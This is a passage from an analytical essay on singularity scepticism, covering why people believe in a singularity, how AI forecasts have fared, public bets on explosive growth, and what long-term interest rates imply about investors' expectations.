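The end of paid work would probably affect the most people. Most adults live on wages or depend on somebody who does, and jobs also give people status. A society in which most people got neither income nor status from work would be as different from ours as ours is from a village of subsistence farmers. The evidence on unemployment suggests that how people experienced this change would depend on how income was distributed. Lost income explains most of the harm that unemployment does, and lost status adds to it, whereas retirees lose little purchasing power and no status. Much longer lives, non-human minds and the loss of collective control over the future would also matter.

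| Change | Sceptical arguments that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Work no longer provides income and status | Bottlenecks, slow diffusion, uneven ability |
| Much longer lives | Slow diffusion, especially clinical trials |
| Minds that are not human | Uneven ability, doubts about machine consciousness |
| Loss of collective control | Diminishing returns to self-improvement, people's power to limit what AI may do |

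The right-hand column contains nothing from the mundane universe. All four changes are physically possible, and people could adapt to most of them, though not to a loss of control that killed them.

The arrival of new minds is the hardest to judge. In an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks people see consciousness in chatbots because chatbots handle words rather than, say, numbers. Even if Seth is right, daily life could change if people treated AI as a friend or an authority. Geraci reports that when robots first came to Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought them flowers. Even deBoer, who writes of a universe that "will never change", can easily imagine a significant part of humanity spending almost all its time in virtual reality within a decade or two, disconnected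 from actual human life.

Others think people lost control long ago. Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity* treats today's debate as a footnote to the bewilderment of the last few centuries, when people built vast social and technical systems that perhaps nobody can understand. Nobody fully understands the world economy, but people still do its work, so they can strike, vote or refuse to take part. Machines that did the work instead would weaken all of those powers. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns in Prospect that building regulation around "a future fantasy" hides where power lies now. If he is right, control could pass to a handful of companies without superintelligence.

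### Why do people believe in a singularity?

Many sceptics also try to explain why people believe in a singularity, and the oldest explanation is religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. All three appear in Kurzweil and Moravec, who lament the limits of the body, expect a paradise in cyberspace, and propose moving people's minds into machines. They also promise to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail, and Kurzweil has written of the need for a new religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which the singularity does happen, calls it "the Rapture for nerds" (SF Encyclopedia).

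Sceptics draw different conclusions from the resemblance. In 2010 Geraci thought the promises deserved study whether or not they were plausible, but later wrote in *Engineering Prophecies* that the religious connections cast doubt on the prophecies themselves. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in 2026, goes furthest and argues that the warnings are less relevant to policy because they resemble old apocalypses.

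The pattern fits Kurzweil's promises much better than it fits recent warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that Christian movements of this kind expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas people now fear that technology will destroy civilisation. It looks instead for a social cause of these fears, since people have also expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to end civilisation. But it accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction should be evaluated separately.

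Another explanation is money. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that doom may be partly a marketing strategy for some, and warns against companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. Marketing could explain why a company would advertise the danger of its own product, since the danger implies that the product is powerful. This explanation is less convincing in the case of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest and set off the panic of September 2026.

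In the Prospect essay *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and he blames the press for trusting them. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender complains in the essay that journalists ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Insiders have interests to protect, but they also see models and data that nobody else can.

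deBoer's explanation is psychological. He thinks many people yearn for a "great fissure" that would divide their lives into before and after, and that AI gives rational people an excuse to be irrational. On his view, the temporal Copernican principle is partly a defence against this wish.

All these explanations might be correct and the singularity might still come, because the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Origins do matter when we rely on somebody's word. Imagine that you give a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and an expert warns you of it. If the expert would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to 33 percent. If money or vanity would lead the expert to give the warning 80 percent of the time when there was no danger, your estimate should rise only to 11 percent. Learning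 about the motive moves your estimate back towards 10 percent, but gives you no reason to go below it.

Sceptics also have reasons to want their predictions to be true. One of deBoer's readers replied that it is more comforting to believe the future will resemble the present than to think of the wonders one will not live to see. An ordinary future would also protect people's pensions, careers and training. Véliz says that desire influences all our predictions, yet she thinks the forecasters who give low odds of catastrophe are probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but her point about desire doesn't support the low forecasts, because it applies to them too.

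People's motives for making a claim matter least when outsiders can check it. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step is just as valid if a company published it purely to raise its share price. The 10 percent estimate of the chance of extinction and a sceptic's estimate of nearly zero both rest on the judgement of the people who give them, so motives matter more there.

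## How have the forecasts held up, and what are people betting on?

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, whatever the forecaster's motives were. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, and the two should be judged separately. Sceptics have a poor record of predicting AI's abilities and a good record so far of predicting its effects, though hardly anyone on either side expected large effects by 2026.

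### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985. He and Allen Newell had already forecast in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, after 39 years. It is harder to say when the theorem forecast came true. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a small question in algebra, in 1996, but machines solved nothing on the scale of the Navier–Stokes problem until 2026. Computers did eventually do what Simon and Newell forecast in 1958, but they took about four times as long as predicted, or longer.

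In 2012, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' predictions looked much like amateurs', and failed predictions looked much like those still open. People seem to say "about twenty years" when they think something is possible but can't see how to do it.

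A date like that carries little information, but this is no reason to think AI is far away, because forecasts can also be much too late. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

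### AI's abilities

The clearest test of the sceptics comes from the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists. Four of its questions about AI now have answers. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

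| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have given the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. But the same progress in language models raised all four scores, so the specialists' real advantage is probably closer to the two- to fourfold margin on each question.

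Forecasts about green technology suggest one reason not to make too much of the AI specialists' greater accuracy. For 2024, climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, so they may simply be optimistic about whatever they work on.

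Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also beat most individual forecasters in the tournament. Extending the trend would have worked well for AI since then too. But extending the trend in AI's abilities predicts very rapid progress, while extending the trend in the economy predicts growth of 2 or 3 percent. People who expect explosive growth think the trend in abilities will continue and push output well above its own trend.

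In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd is a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test.

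| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

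Todd was more bullish than most people on the two tests, so most people underestimated the results by more than he did. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though not by much. Someone who took a company leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

He blames his misses largely on forecasters' uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries.

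Todd's headline is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who looked only one year ahead did much better. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 too low on simple computer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, they expected 88 percent and the best model scored 81. All these results come from one period of rapid progress, which would make anyone who habitually expects fast progress look more accurate.

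### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is harder to put down to luck because it is broader. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a story called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described AI's progress year by year. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
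|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is 19 right out of 35, which is impressive for a detailed story about a field that changed so much. But the share that was right fell from 78 percent in 2022 to 44 percent in 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on earlier guesses. The grades are one reader's judgement, and they can include credit for predictions that were already likely to come true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the mistakes. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had expected, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. He predicted the first two events too late, and the third error was about AI's effect on society.

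Progress has been slower than his later scenario, *AI 2027*, described. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench scores and the speed-up of AI research lagged, while revenue was slightly ahead. If that pace continued, the takeoff to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the assessment put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

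By October 2026 Todd could cite an estimate of 70 to 90 percent. The scenario also has AI speeding up AI software progress 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In its November assessment, METR attributed about four-fifths of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which would mean AI sped up progress there about 1.7-fold. METR measured benchmark gains, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but actual progress is no longer far behind the part of the scenario that sceptics most doubted.

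### Revenue and effects

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, but not how much AI has changed their lives or businesses. The cautious forecasters underestimated it too, expecting in the 2025 survey about half of what the leading AI companies went on to earn. *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

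Some enthusiasts' forecasts were too high. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do?*, a check by readers in March, found that the best figure was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, but neither had done so alone by September. Todd's median forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

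Even when AI revenue beats forecasts, it is small relative to the economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.3 percent of American output, and some of it comes from abroad. If that revenue tripled every year from 2026, it would reach about 8 percent of output in 2029. That would be extraordinary for an industry, but it would not be explosive economic growth, because much of the money would replace spending on something else.

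In 2025 Todd agreed with most forecasters that the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while". Jobs and output have done so, apart from weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. Sceptics were right about this, but the result does little to favour their view over that of enthusiasts such as Todd, who expected the same.

Some enthusiasts have made bolder forecasts that can soon be checked. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 at the latest (quoted in Precariat Musings, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, 2026). Todd's rule for company leaders would extend that deadline to August 2030. But the rule was derived mainly from claims about what AI can do, and Suleyman's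 forecast also requires employers to use it.

### deBoer's seventeen conditions

In the same month, deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. To win, deBoer needs all of 17 conditions to hold on that date. They include these:

- Unemployment is no higher than 18 percent.
- Output, after inflation, is between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its level of February 2026.
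- Output per hour has not grown by more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over the three years.
- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35 percent.
- Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has not fallen by more than 45 percent.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

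Alexander declined those terms. He said his median date for artificial general intelligence was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years, but that he would make the same bet for 2036. This fits the odds that readers of Astral Codex Ten quote him as giving, which are a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2027, and a 25 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than three years later. Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 16 chance of that fast path, which would mostly finish after deBoer's deadline. One reader offered to bet against the forecast at three to one, based on whether employment fell by the end of 2027. Others replied that the 2027 date referred to what AI could do, and that employers would take longer to use it.

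Critics found the limits absurdly wide. Unemployment of 18 percent would be the worst since the Great Depression, yet deBoer could still win the bet. Commenting on Kling in *AI and the Economy*, he sensibly explained that unemployment had reached 15 percent in the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI, and he didn't want to lose because of some other disaster. He added that if AI was about to put huge numbers of people out of work, as people kept telling him, the limit should be easy to break.

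The output condition alone would let deBoer win with growth of 10 percent a year, but the productivity condition in practice lowers that limit to roughly 6 percent. Output can't rise by 35 percent while output per hour rises by no more than 20 percent unless people also work about 12 percent more hours. Explosive growth of 15 percent a year would certainly lose him the bet.

The weakest condition is the one about occupations. American statisticians sort jobs into about two dozen broad groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. If each category had a 1 in 1,000 chance of halving in three years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would halve is about 2 percent for 22 broad groups and 55 percent for 800 detailed occupations. The number of interpreters and translators could halve while the rest of the economy went on as before,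 and deBoer would lose even though his view of the economy was right.

Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, seem to share this worry. They gave deBoer a 60 percent chance in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* Another market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, has a separate probability for each condition. The lowest are 71 percent for the occupation clause and 78 percent for the productivity clause, and the others range from 85 to 92 percent. If all 17 conditions were independent, his chance of winning would be only 8 percent, so traders must think that most of them would fail together or not at all. The individual probabilities are probably too low, since few people will tie up play money for three years to correct odds of 90 percent.

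The economist Arnold Kling also gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning, though he isn't an AI sceptic. He thinks many or all of the bet's limits will be broken within six or eight years. A win for deBoer in 2029 would refute Suleyman and anyone else who expects upheaval by then, but it would not contradict Kling's forecast or Alexander's.

If the deadline moved to 2036, the limits would have to change too. Output growth of 35 percent over ten years is only 3 percent a year, slightly above the usual American rate, so Alexander could win the bet after a good decade without any help from AI.

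### Moll against MacAskill

In August 2026, Ben Moll and William MacAskill used X to settle the terms of a bet, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out. MacAskill's side wins if public data show that, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person after inflation is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because the baseline is the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as people, even if statisticians one day include AI systems in the population.

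MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Three others joined, which brought the stakes to $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against it. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even with a 20 percent chance of winning. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll that it is lower, so 20 percent isn't a joint estimate.

MacAskill's true probability may be well above 20 percent, because the bet pays him in a world where money is plentiful and his winnings would matter less. He would give them to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, but by a year of 15 percent growth it may be late to start that work. MacAskill, at least, is far from the median superforecaster of 2022, who gave a 5 percent chance to growth that fast at any time before 2100.

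A win for MacAskill would settle the argument about explosive growth, but a win for Moll would leave much of it unresolved. Moll would win even if output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans almost twice as rich. He would then have been mostly wrong about growth, since he and Alex Imas had called growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely.

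### Feast, famine and the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky runs longer and also covers disaster. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier twenty-year period.

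Output quadruples in twenty years if it grows 7.2 percent a year, while growth of 3 percent a year raises it by 80 percent. A long, fast boom would therefore count under the bet even if growth never reached Moll's threshold. The bet's weakness is that a nuclear war or a pandemic could halve world output without AI. Caplan, who also judges the bet, has promised to count production that official figures miss, such as the output of factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes.

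The three bets measure such different things that their results could seem to conflict. Suppose growth in America and the world stays near 3 percent until the end of 2028, then rises permanently to 9 percent. deBoer would win in 2029 if no occupation had collapsed, Moll would win in 2033, and Karnofsky would win in about 2043.

None of these bets pays out if everybody dies. Caplan found a way round that in 2017, when he bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that people would still be walking on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. The optimist pays in advance, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end of the world. If the world survives, the pessimist repays it with a bonus. Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn had accepted a similar wager.

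Such a bet is in effect a loan. If Caplan handed over $100 and got back $200 ten years later, he would earn 7.2 percent a year. A borrower who expects the world to end before the debt is due should find almost any interest rate attractive, so the rate that lenders and borrowers agree on is some evidence of how likely they think the end is.

### What interest rates say

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to the whole bond market. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates after inflation would be high, whether investors expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer later, or to die soon, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With fewer people lending and more borrowing, rates have to rise.

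In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate of income per person, and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If growth were about to rise to 15 percent for good, the rate would be 16 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should reach every asset, including American government bonds that have nothing to do with AI.

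Chow, Halperin and Mazlish saw that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument as a way of forecasting AI from market prices.

America's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5 percent when the argument first appeared and a little over 2.5 percent in the middle of 2025. Both figures are far below 16 percent. But investors can be fairly worried about AI without bond yields rising very much. For example, a bond might pay $100 after inflation in 30 years. If buyers think there is a 10 percent chance that the money will be worthless to them by then, because they will be dead or extremely rich, they should pay at most 10 percent less for the bond.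 That discount adds only about a third of a percentage point to the bond's yearly yield over 30 years.

| Chance that the money will be worthless when the bond pays | Most this can add to a 30-year rate | Most this can add to a 10-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 75% | 4.6 points | 13.9 points |

Interest rates have risen about one percentage point since 2023, the most that a 25 percent chance of a singularity within ten years could explain, but government borrowing and central banks' sales of bonds are likelier causes. Rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't think a singularity within ten years is more likely than not. We can't tell from rates whether investors put the chance at 2 percent or 15, and much of the argument is about chances in that range.

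Later work has mostly strengthened the case that investors aren't expecting a break. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to households in proportion to the wealth they hold when it arrives. Households race to acquire assets beforehand, so lenders demand much higher interest. In the main scenarios, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race. If people expect such AI, rates should therefore jump well before it arrives. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard theory, this means investors were lowering their estimates of future growth, of the chance of catastrophe, or of both.

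The theory may be wrong about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having ten times as many of the goods people already buy would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods could make it more valuable. If AI might offer an expensive treatment that added thirty healthy years to life, people would want to save for it, which would push rates down. Philip Trammell's argument about new goods and GDP rests on the same idea, so an economy transformed by AI could conceivably have both modest measured growth and modest interest rates.

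Some people also doubt that bond traders have thought about superintelligence. In *AGI and the EMH*, a discussion named after the efficient-market hypothesis (the theory that prices already reflect what investors know), one reader replied that this is another way of saying the market is inefficient. If traders were ignoring superintelligence, people who expected it could borrow cheaply for decades and profit. But those people can't borrow without limit, they may wait years for rates to move, and much of the profit would arrive when they needed it least. A few well-informed people could therefore be right but lack the money or patience to move the price.

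Share prices suggest something different, since investors valued Anthropic very highly even during a sell-off. A reader of Astral Codex Ten considered both and concluded that AI will be lucrative but not disruptive enough to affect other prices. The bond market implies roughly the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar. Long-term rates could move within days if investors changed their minds, but Moll and MacAskill may have to wait until early 2034 for the official figures.
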